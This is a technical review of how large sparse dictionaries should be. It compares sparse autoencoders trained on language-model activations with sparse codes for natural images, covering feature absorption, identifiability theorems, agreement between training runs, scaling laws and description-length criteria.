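These measurements agree with the theory but do not show that the SAE is optimal. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for optimality, so a poor dictionary could also meet them. Dorrell tested only pairs and selected groups. The theory also has no encoder, whereas the SAE's encoder limits which codes it can produce.

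### When does a dictionary stop growing?

Dorrell's condition explains why particular pairs can't coexist, but not how far splitting can go. *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (Bach, Mairal and Ponce, 2008) had already answered the second question for a dictionary of unlimited size. With an L1 penalty on the coefficients and elements of fixed length, an optimal solution makes each data point its own element, so every point uses a single coefficient.

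The reason is that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. If the elements have length 1,

$$\sum_i |a_i| \;\ge\; \Big\| \sum_i a_i d_i \Big\|$$

The L1 penalty is at least the length of the reconstruction. The two are equal only if every active element points in the same direction as the reconstruction, or in the opposite direction with a negative coefficient. So if a data point uses two elements with different directions, a new element aligned with its reconstruction would produce the same reconstruction with a lower penalty.

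A larger dictionary can remove the excess L1, which is the gap between the two sides of this inequality. Composition, absorption and tiling all reduce it. For a blue square or the word "short", the two sides are 2 and 1.41, so the excess is 0.59. For four latents on a circle, the two sides are 1.27 and 1 on average, so the average excess is 0.27.

Bach and colleagues placed no restriction on the sign of the coefficients, so their result covers the usual image models as well as SAEs. They considered the result a flaw, because a dictionary that merely copies the data has learned nothing about it. They proposed an additional penalty on the squared coefficients to keep dictionaries small. They also cautioned that training could settle at a poorer local optimum even with a very large dictionary.

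Growth can end much earlier for some data. Dorrell gives two reasons:

- Data points that lie on the same ray from the offset $b$ can share an element, since they differ only in their distance from $b$.
- Data points within a distance $\lambda$ of $b$ need no element at all, because the penalty would outweigh the reduction in error. (Dorrell writes the penalty as $2\lambda$ times the L1, so that the threshold is exactly $\lambda$.)

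Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 elements on points that form a cross in a plane. For a small penalty, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, which here is the centre of the cross. The four arms are then rays from that point, and only four of the 30 elements were ever active. If coefficients could also be negative, two elements would be enough for a cross centred on the origin, because opposite arms lie on the same line.

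Dorrell also derives a test for whether more elements would help. If a dictionary is at a local optimum and no residual is longer than $\lambda$, it is the best dictionary of any size. This test is hard to pass because, at an optimum, every active element has an overlap of exactly $\lambda$ with the residual. If two active elements are at an angle $\varphi$ to each other, the residual must be at least $\lambda/\cos(\varphi/2)$ long, which is more than $\lambda$. So adding elements stops helping only once no data point uses two elements with different directions.

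The SAEs in the GPT-2 series are far from that point, since even the largest had about 44 latents active per token. The 10× image dictionaries are also far from it, with at least ten elements used per patch. The wide limit therefore predicts how dictionaries change as they grow, not what they look like now. It also helps explain why Makelov and colleagues found that 1,000 random latents beat the best two on data from two round clusters. The points in a round cluster lie in slightly different directions, so extra elements can reduce the objective even if the clusters have no parts.

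### What differs between the two fields

Since the limit is the same, differences in how the dictionaries grow must come from something other than the basic objective. These are the main candidates:

| | Image dictionaries | SAEs on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the data | mostly continuous: position, angle, scale | many categories within categories, some continuous shapes |
| Coefficients | usually positive or negative | never negative |
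| How the coefficients are found | iteratively, with competition between elements | in one pass through an encoder |
| What people want from an element | an accurate, sparse description of the image | a signal for every case of a concept |

The clearest evidence that the data matter is that the same SAE method recovered independent features in toy experiments but absorbed hierarchical ones. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports this pattern for such studies in general. For the independent case, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) proved in *Dictionary Identification* that the true dictionary is very likely to be a local optimum if its elements are active independently with Gaussian strengths, it has as many elements as the data have dimensions, and no two elements are too similar. The number of samples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of elements.

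The excess L1 also explains why splitting could be more conspicuous than tiling. If a dictionary already has 24 latents on a circle, adding another 24 reduces the average L1 by only 0.004 whenever the feature is present, or about 0.00018 per added latent. A single latent that replaces two perpendicular latents of strength 1 reduces L1 by 0.59 whenever both would be active. The merged latent therefore reduces the overall average L1 by more than another circle latent would, even if its combination is about 3,000 times rarer than the circle. Text contains a huge number of rare combinations, so a growing SAE can keep finding them long after its circles have enough latents.

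This comparison is inferred from the objective rather than measured, and it simplifies both sides. Image edges vary continuously in four ways, so the benefit of tiling them more finely declines more slowly than it does for a circle. Images also contain combinations worth merging. The gratings in the 10× dictionary may be an example, since one grating can replace several parallel stripes that often occur together.

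Photographs may even have hierarchies that an ordinary sparse code can't represent. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) points out that the L1 penalty treats every element separately, so it can't model interactions between them. *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (Jenatton, 2010) describes a penalty for elements arranged in a tree, under which a patch can use an element only if it also uses the element's parent. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) reports that when a dictionary was trained this way on 50,000 patches of 16×16 pixels, coarse patterns tended to appear near the root and fine ones near the leaves. Children often looked like sharper versions of their parents, with small variations.

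So an image dictionary can contain both parents and children if the penalty allows it. The researchers chose the tree beforehand, and the penalty forced parent and child to be active together, so this doesn't show that photographs are naturally organised as trees. In a test of filling in missing pixels, the tree helped mainly when the patches were noisy.

The proof about labradors and dogs relies on coefficients that can't be negative. If coefficients can have either sign, the same small change doesn't always help. Suppose the parent and child have perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, each with strength 1 and a random sign. With separate elements, the L1 is 2 whenever both are present. If the child's element becomes $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the L1 falls to 1.41 when the signs agree. When they differ, the child's element adds $f_1$ with the wrong sign, the parent's element has to correct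 this, and the L1 rises to 3.41. The average is 2.41, so absorption makes the code worse.

A signed code needs another element, $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, before merging helps. This could protect general elements in image dictionaries of moderate size, because an edge in a photograph can go from light to dark or from dark to light. The protection is weaker when the signs of the two elements' coefficients are related. Two elements along the same edge probably tend to have matching signs, so merging them would help almost as much as it does in an SAE. This is also a calculation, not an experimental result. Training SAEs with signed and unsigned latents on the same activations and comparing their absorption rates would test it.

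Some evidence suggests that sign restrictions affect which latents an SAE learns. Dorrell cites Sun and colleagues, who found pairs of latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 that point in opposite directions and are active on 10 to 50% of tokens. The pairs disappeared when the latents could be negative. Dorrell proves that an optimal non-negative code never needs more than two elements for a one-dimensional quantity. With a small penalty, it needs only one if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time.

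**Inference.** Absorption probably does not arise only because the one-pass encoder lacks the step in which elements compete in image models. The theory predicts that strict parents and children are unstable even with the best possible coefficients. Dorrell shows that the optimal non-negative coefficients follow much the same competition rule as the coefficients in image models. Olshausen and colleagues used an iterative thresholding method with this kind of competition, but with signed coefficients.

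A one-pass encoder is certain to match the optimum only in special cases, such as when all the elements are perpendicular or no two have a positive overlap. The first case allows at most one element per dimension and the second at most two, far fewer than most SAEs have. So apart from the restriction on signs, the theory describes image coding more closely than the SAEs it was meant to explain. A better encoder might change which latents absorb which, but absorption would still make the codes sparser.

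*C²R* (2026) also places the cause in the objective, but for a different reason. It argues that the usual sparsity penalty is computed separately for each input, so nothing encourages an SAE to represent the same concept with the same latents on different inputs. It adds a penalty based on the similarity of decoder directions and on activity across a batch, and reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstructions. This explanation is compatible with Dorrell's theory, in which the parent latent stops firing because that lowers the penalty on each labrador token. If the explanation in *C²R* is right, it should apply to ordinary image codes too, because their penalty is also computed separately for each patch and then summed.

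### The blob that stays silent

Olshausen and colleagues noticed something like absorption in 2009. They observed that a ridge describes a long edge better than a blob does, so the blob will not be active there, even though it may overlap substantially with the image. The blob would respond in a linear code, but in a sparse code an inactive blob means only that another element describes that part of the image better.

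Part of the resemblance to the S latent is exact. Averaging a thin light line over all angles gives a round light spot, so every such line contains some of the spot, much as the "short" latent contains some of the S direction. A dictionary could represent a line as a spot plus a correction for its angle, but that would take two elements instead of one ridge. The objective favours the ridge for the same reason it favours the "short" latent.

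The comparison between blobs and absorption has limits. A line is not a kind of spot in the way that "short" is a word beginning with S. Blobs seem to represent corners and line ends, so a blob may be inactive on long lines because it doesn't represent them. Competition alone can also make a blob inactive, even with a fixed dictionary, whereas absorption changes the child's direction and, in an SAE, the parent's encoder. Chanin and colleagues showed that the model still used the first letter when the S latent was inactive, but there is no comparable evidence that anything is missing when a blob is inactive.

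Researchers don't look for one element in an image dictionary that means "an edge at any angle". In the simple circle model, such an element couldn't exist, because an edge with a light and a dark side is the negative of the edge facing the opposite way, so the two average to zero. Dogs of different breeds can share a direction that means "dog", so a general element is possible, and researchers can notice when it misses some dogs. Some continuous features in networks may also have a shared direction. For example, the curve neurons of InceptionV1 have no negative outputs, so their sum is positive for almost any curve.

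Olshausen and colleagues noted that the task will ultimately determine which structure a code needs to extract. An SAE user who wants to detect every mention of a concept cares about each missed case. But image researchers mostly judged their dictionaries by reconstruction, sparsity and likeness to cells in the visual cortex, and a blob that stays silent when its pattern is present harms none of these. The extent of absorption in image dictionaries is therefore unknown. One could measure it as Chanin and colleagues did for letters, by training a classifier to detect a coarse pattern in patches and counting how often the matching element is silent when the pattern is there.

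## Can the right size be measured?

Adding elements improves the sparse coding objective until no data point uses two elements with different directions, and the dictionaries people train are far from that limit. Choosing between 10,000 and 100,000 latents therefore requires a criterion from outside the objective, and researchers have used three. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a network has a set of true features, in which case the right size is the number of those features. Others choose the size that gives the shortest total description of the data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. On that view, the right size is whichever works best for the task.

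### When the data have one true dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out when a dictionary of $m$ elements can be recovered from the data alone, if each data point combines at most $k$ of the elements. The data never determine the order of the elements or their lengths, since doubling an element and halving its coefficients gives the same data. The sparse coding is unique if every other dictionary that reproduces the data with at most $k$ elements per data point differs only in these two ways.

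The dictionary first has to satisfy the spark condition, meaning that two different codes with at most $k$ active elements never produce the same data point. This is true exactly when any $2k$ elements are linearly independent, so that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The data therefore need at least $2k$ dimensions. The GPT-2 SAEs have enough, with about 44 active latents in 768 dimensions. The 10× image dictionary with 100 active functions per patch can't satisfy the condition, because the patches have only about 100 effective dimensions.

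Hillar and Sommer prove that if the condition holds, and the data include enough examples of every combination of $k$ elements, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly with $k$ active elements is the true one. It doesn't matter which algorithm found it. With randomly drawn coefficients, $k + 1$ examples of each combination are enough. For 1,000 elements with 10 active, that is about $3 \times 10^{24}$ data points, whereas Olshausen and colleagues trained on about a million patches. Hillar and Sommer say that recovery in computer experiments seems to need less data than their theorems require.

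They also describe an experiment in which researchers compressed 16×16 patches of photographs to half their size with a random matrix and learned a dictionary from the result. The dictionary's elements looked like noise. But when the researchers correlated the coefficients with the original patches, Gabor-like edges appeared, so the compression had preserved the code. This suggests that sparse codes for photographs are fairly reproducible. The result doesn't show which dictionary size is right, because the theorem compares only dictionaries with equal numbers of elements.

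### When the dictionary has the wrong number of elements

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, allow the data to contain noise and the learned dictionary to have a different number of elements, $\bar m$. If the reconstruction error is small enough, they prove that $\bar m$ can't be less than $m$. If it is somewhat larger, the learned dictionary still contains, up to noise, at least

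$$m - (r-1)(\bar m - m)$$

of the true elements, where $r$ is the number of combinations in which each element occurs.

The earlier example of coloured shapes has six elements (three colours and three shapes), and each occurs in three combinations, so $r = 3$. If the six directions are linearly independent, a dictionary with seven elements must contain at least four of them, and one with eight must contain at least two. A dictionary with nine elements is not guaranteed to contain any.

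The guarantee also requires the strengths of colour and shape to vary independently. If every image contains its colour and shape in equal parts, a single "blue square" element reproduces every blue square, and there is no evidence in the data of separate elements for blue and square. Either six elements with two active at a time or nine elements with one active can then reproduce the same data. So the dictionary has a true size only if the number of active elements is specified.

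These results suggest measuring the right size by fixing $k$, enlarging the dictionary until the error falls to the level of the noise, and taking the smallest size that gets there. The GPT-2 series is close to such an experiment, since the SAEs with 3,072 latents or more all use 42 to 44 latents per token. The error fell at every step up to 98,304 latents and never reached a floor. The true number of features may be larger than that, the activations may not be sums of about 44 features from a fixed list, or training may have missed the best dictionary at some sizes. We can't tell from the errors alone which explanation is right.

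There are good reasons to doubt that text meets these conditions. Garfinkle and Hillar require that the combinations containing a given element have no other element in common. Every token with the feature "short" also has the feature "starts with S", which breaks this rule, so the theorem gives no guarantee in the situation that leads to feature absorption in SAEs. Circles break the spark condition if two of the elements that tile them can be active together, because those elements lie in one plane, where any three directions are linearly dependent.

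*Position* (2025) connects the theorems to SAEs. It argues that if a TopK SAE reconstructs its training data with zero error, and the data include every possible code with $k$ active latents, its dictionary must satisfy the spark condition. This result is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the true features. But real SAEs have considerable error, and a code with "short" and without "starts with S" never occurs in text. *Position* notes that nobody can verify full coverage on finite data, so researchers have to approximate it with diverse text. Checking the dictionary directly isn't practical either, because computing the spark is NP-hard (*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, 2025), so no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for every large dictionary.

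### What SAEs with different random starts share

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that evaluating whether an SAE has recovered the true concepts requires access to those concepts. It proposes a weaker test, identifiability, which an SAE meets if independent training runs, given unlimited data, would produce approximately the same dictionary and codes. If two runs disagree, at least one has failed to find the true features, so agreement is necessary for recovery but doesn't prove it.

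Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers paired each latent of one SAE with a latent of the other to maximize the average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared.

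Many of the others were easy to interpret. One latent responded to abbreviated names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.87). The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who trained a single SAE could easily miss such a latent.

The researchers then trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical run still appeared in no other run. Across the nine runs, more than 100,000 latents occurred only once, about three times the size of a single dictionary. We can conclude that the network has at least that many features only if each unmatched latent is a separate feature that the other runs missed.

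*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for a different explanation. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a similar decoder direction. About 52% of the latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%.

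The unstable latents mostly responded to surface features of text, such as words that begin with "wr". Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for their lower frequency. Individual unstable latents didn't reappear in other runs, but as a group they filled much the same part of activation space in each run, so the runs had apparently divided the same region in different ways.

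The researchers showed with synthetic data that this can happen. They used 100 true features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. We would expect this because elements in one plane violate the spark condition. The experiment doesn't prove that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge.

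Agreement falls as dictionaries grow. Paulo and Belrose found this when they varied the number of latents on Pythia and kept everything else the same. The published percentages follow the same order, though they come from different models and partly different matching rules:

| Source | Model | Latents | Sparsity | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 3,072 | L1 | 94% have a match |
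| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | TopK | 75% chance of reappearing, on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | TopK | 42% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | TopK | 30% shared |

Paulo and Belrose take this as a sign that SAEs diverge with scale. They may be right, but a larger dictionary can have a smaller share of reproducible latents and still have more of them. Thirty percent of 131,072 is about 39,000 shared latents, more than the whole Pythia dictionary contains. *A Theory of Atomic Features* also reported that the number of stable features kept growing with size. If the number of reproducible latents in one model levelled off as the width grew, that would be much better evidence for a finite list than a high percentage at one width.

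Part of the disagreement could come from too little training, since a larger dictionary contains rarer latents with fewer examples to learn from. In the Pythia experiments, longer training increased the overlap, and the latents that all nine runs shared were the most frequently active. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

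*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists four conditions for runs with more and less data to learn the same features. The runs must have the same objective, the data must represent that objective well, training must come close to its optimum, and all the best solutions must contain the same features. More data can't ensure the last condition. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the many local optima of the SAE objective, but several equally good solutions would also cause it.

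The share of unstable latents also depends on sparsity settings. With dictionary size fixed at 16,384 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 5% were unstable when 32 were active per token and 12% when 80 were active. SAEs with an L1 penalty had fewer than 1% unstable latents but explained less of the variance at similar sparsity (83% with 62 active latents, against 89% for a TopK SAE with 64).

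Choosing the size with the highest agreement would therefore favour small dictionaries and the L1 penalty, even where they leave out more. The GPT-2 SAE with 768 latents has no latent for "make sure", and if every run lacked one, their agreement would not reveal the omission. Agreement works better for choosing which latents to keep. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the result. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. They fixed the size in advance, however, so their method improves a dictionary of a given size but does not identify which size to use.

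### Why reconstruction error has no best size

A larger dictionary can always contain a smaller one, so with ideal training, error at a given sparsity never rises as the dictionary grows. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error of TopK SAEs followed a power law in the total number of latents and the number of active latents, plus a term that adding latents does not remove. To show that the method scales, they trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

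The GPT-2 series has a similar shape. Under a pure power law, each doubling would reduce the error by the same percentage, but here the reductions shrink from 18% to 6%. If the absolute gains keep shrinking at their average rate, the error will approach a floor slightly below 1, compared with 1.14 for the largest SAE. The floor doesn't identify a right size, because someone still has to decide when the remaining gain is too small to justify a larger dictionary.

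Templeton and colleagues used scaling laws only to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between more latents and more training steps. For each amount, some combination gives the lowest loss. In their experiments, the best number of latents and the best number of steps both grew roughly as power laws with the amount of computation. This is useful for planning a training run, but the best number of latents depends on the computation available, so it can't be a property of the language model.

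### Adding up the bits for images

An objective can have a minimum at some dictionary size only if it includes a term that grows with the dictionary. *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* (Lewicki and Olshausen, 1999) compares image dictionaries by calculating how probable the images are given the dictionary, and by measuring the entropy of the coefficients, which is the number of bits needed to store them. Learned dictionaries coded natural scenes more efficiently than standard Fourier and wavelet ones, and adding functions produced denser coverage of position, orientation and scale. These results show the benefit of learning a dictionary from the data, but they don't determine how large it should be.

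Kreutz-Delgado, Murray and colleagues compared sizes more directly in *Dictionary learning algorithms for sparse representation* (2003). On natural images, their overcomplete dictionaries needed fewer bits per pixel and had lower squared error than complete ones, which have as many elements as dimensions. Since both improved, the result doesn't depend on how one trades bits against accuracy. It puts the best size above 1× but doesn't identify a particular value.

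The 2009 measurements by Olshausen and colleagues suggest why the gain should run out. Their 2.5× and 5× dictionaries both reached 13 decibels with about 25 active functions. Identifying which 25 of 250 functions are active takes about 114 bits, and identifying 25 of 500 takes about 140. If the coefficients take the same number of bits, the larger dictionary needs 26 more bits per patch for the same accuracy. At a little over 8 decibels, where the codes are sparser, the 10× dictionary needed 10 active functions and the 2.5× dictionary about 12. With 6 bits per coefficient, either dictionary takes about 138 bits, because the larger one's savings on coefficients offset the extra bits needed to identify its active functions.

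Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2007), in *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models*, used Bayesian model comparison to find the right dictionary size. This method calculates how probable the images are under a model of a given size, averaged over all the dictionaries and codes the model allows. A larger model spreads its probability over more possible sets of images, so extra elements lower this average unless they fit the photographs sufficiently better. The user therefore doesn't have to set a separate penalty on size.

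After checking the method on artificial data, they applied it to natural images, assuming that the coefficients follow a Student-t distribution, which has a peak at zero and heavy tails. The best models were extremely sparse, but the best dictionary was only modestly overcomplete. This is consistent with the richer shapes that Olshausen and colleagues found at 10×, because a dictionary can contain interesting shapes and still have more elements than the images justify. Assuming a different distribution for the coefficients could also favour a different size.

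### Adding up the bits for activations

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression*. They treat an SAE as a way of communicating activations and prefer the one that describes them in the fewest bits at a given accuracy. They argue that researchers who only minimise error and the number of active latents will end up with very wide, very sparse SAEs. Counting bits penalises width, because naming one latent takes more bits in a large dictionary than in a small one.

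They demonstrated the method on images of handwritten digits. A dictionary could memorise whole digits, so each image needs one element from a huge list, or it could consist of tiny fragments, so each image needs many elements from a short list. The shortest descriptions came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose elements were line segments. The result is appealing because people also think of digits as made of strokes, but it comes from a small dataset where a person can judge the answer by eye.

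A rough calculation on the GPT-2 series shows how sensitive the method is. Suppose each latent activation takes 6 bits. If the residual spreads evenly over $d$ dimensions, reducing the error from $e_1$ to $e_2$ saves $\frac{d}{2}\log_2(e_1/e_2)$ bits when sending the residual at a fixed accuracy. The table gives bits per token. The totals leave out the bits needed to send the smallest SAE's residual, which are the same for every row.

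| Latents | Naming the active latents | Their activations | Saved on the residual ($d = 768$) | Total ($d = 768$) | Total ($d = 384$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 202 | 211 | 0 | 413 | 413 |
| 6,144 | 371 | 263 | 284 | 350 | 492 |
| 49,152 | 489 | 254 | 449 | 294 | 519 |
| 98,304 | 548 | 263 | 482 | 329 | 570 |

Of the eight SAEs, the one with 49,152 latents needs the fewest bits if the residual fills all 768 dimensions, but the smallest needs the fewest if the residual fills half of them. The best size therefore depends on how many dimensions the residual fills, which the error figures don't include. Sending the dictionary itself hardly matters, because at 16 bits per number, spread over the 300 million training tokens, even the largest adds only about 4 bits per token.

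The calculation also assumes that every latent is equally likely to be active. Real latents differ greatly in frequency, and a good code gives common ones shorter codewords, which would help the large dictionaries. A careful analysis could measure both properties, but the user would still have to choose the required accuracy, as Fel and colleagues did when they compared block sizes by description length and allowed an error of 20% of the variance.

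### Does one width win on practical tasks?

Early results favoured large SAEs. Gao and colleagues tested whether their SAEs recovered features they expected to find, whether people could explain when latents were active, and whether each latent affected only a few of the model's outputs. All these measures generally improved with size. Later tests did not agree, so the advice is not simply to train the largest SAE possible.

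Later tests gave different results. Bussmann and colleagues report that larger SAEs reach a lower training loss but often do worse on downstream tasks, whereas scaling up in ordinary deep learning tends to improve both. They cite an early version of *SAEBench* (2025), in which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of eight designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and tested all of them on the same measures. These include how well a few latents identify a known property of a text, how much absorption occurs, and how well one can remove an unwanted association. Improvements in the usual measures, such as error at a given sparsity, did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks.

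The best width also depended on the design. Nested SAEs did slightly worse than others on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with width. Bussmann and colleagues found that nested SAEs often performed as well or better on tasks as they grew, while other designs got worse. This suggests that absorption causes much of the loss in wide SAEs, since nesting counteracts absorption and size alone should have harmed nested SAEs too.

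Even within one design, different tasks favour different widths. In the first-letter experiments, smaller dictionaries absorbed less and worked better for editing the model's spelling, but very small dictionaries hedge much more. Finding rare concepts takes a wide dictionary. By the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found, a dictionary needs about a million live latents to have a good chance of including one for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens.

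Bussmann and colleagues say the usual advice is to train SAEs of several sizes and evaluate each one, which they consider costly. This approach also assumes that the evaluations are sensitive enough to distinguish between sizes. Gerasimov and colleagues ran four tests from *SAEBench* on an ordinary SAE and on one they built from pooled latents, both with 16,384 latents. The pooled SAE scored higher on identifying properties (0.673 against 0.656) and on the interpretability of its latents (0.850 against 0.818), but lower on the two tests of editing concepts. Since two SAEs of the same width can differ this much, a similar difference between two widths means little unless someone trains several SAEs at each.

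Some scores can be high even when the SAE or the network it is trained on has learned very little. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 network with random weights, and some latents still had descriptions that predicted their activity well. Their stability measure did distinguish this network from a trained one, since few of the random network's latents reappeared across runs. A test that can't distinguish a trained network from a random one shouldn't be used to choose between 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

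### The visual cortex as an outside reference

Image dictionaries have a possible reference that SAEs lack, because the primary visual cortex also has to represent natural images. Olshausen and Field pointed out in 1997 that the cortex's code appears to be highly overcomplete. They estimated that in cats, about 25 axons leave the cortex's input layer for every fibre that arrives from the brain region relaying signals from the eyes. Humans have roughly a million such fibres and well over a hundred million cells in the primary visual cortex, so counting all cells gives a ratio above 100.

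These ratios make a 10× dictionary look unexceptional, and helped motivate the experiments at that size. But they don't give the right size for a dictionary of still patches. Cortical cells also respond to motion, colour and differences between the two eyes' views. Some cells may duplicate others to make the signal more reliable, and many only regulate their neighbours. A cell can't fire at a negative rate, so one signed basis function may require two cells. That alone would reduce the cat's ratio from 25 to about 12. The ratio of cells to fibres also depends on what is counted as input and what as output, which is why the two estimates above differ so much.

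The cortex also has to meet demands that the sparse coding objective leaves out, such as speed, energy use and wiring length. The cell count can show that a large overcomplete code is possible and useful to an animal, but the shapes of the cells' preferred patterns are more informative for comparing particular dictionaries. Rehn and Sommer found that a code with few active elements matched the variety of shapes in monkeys much better than one with many, and both of their dictionaries were only 3× overcomplete.
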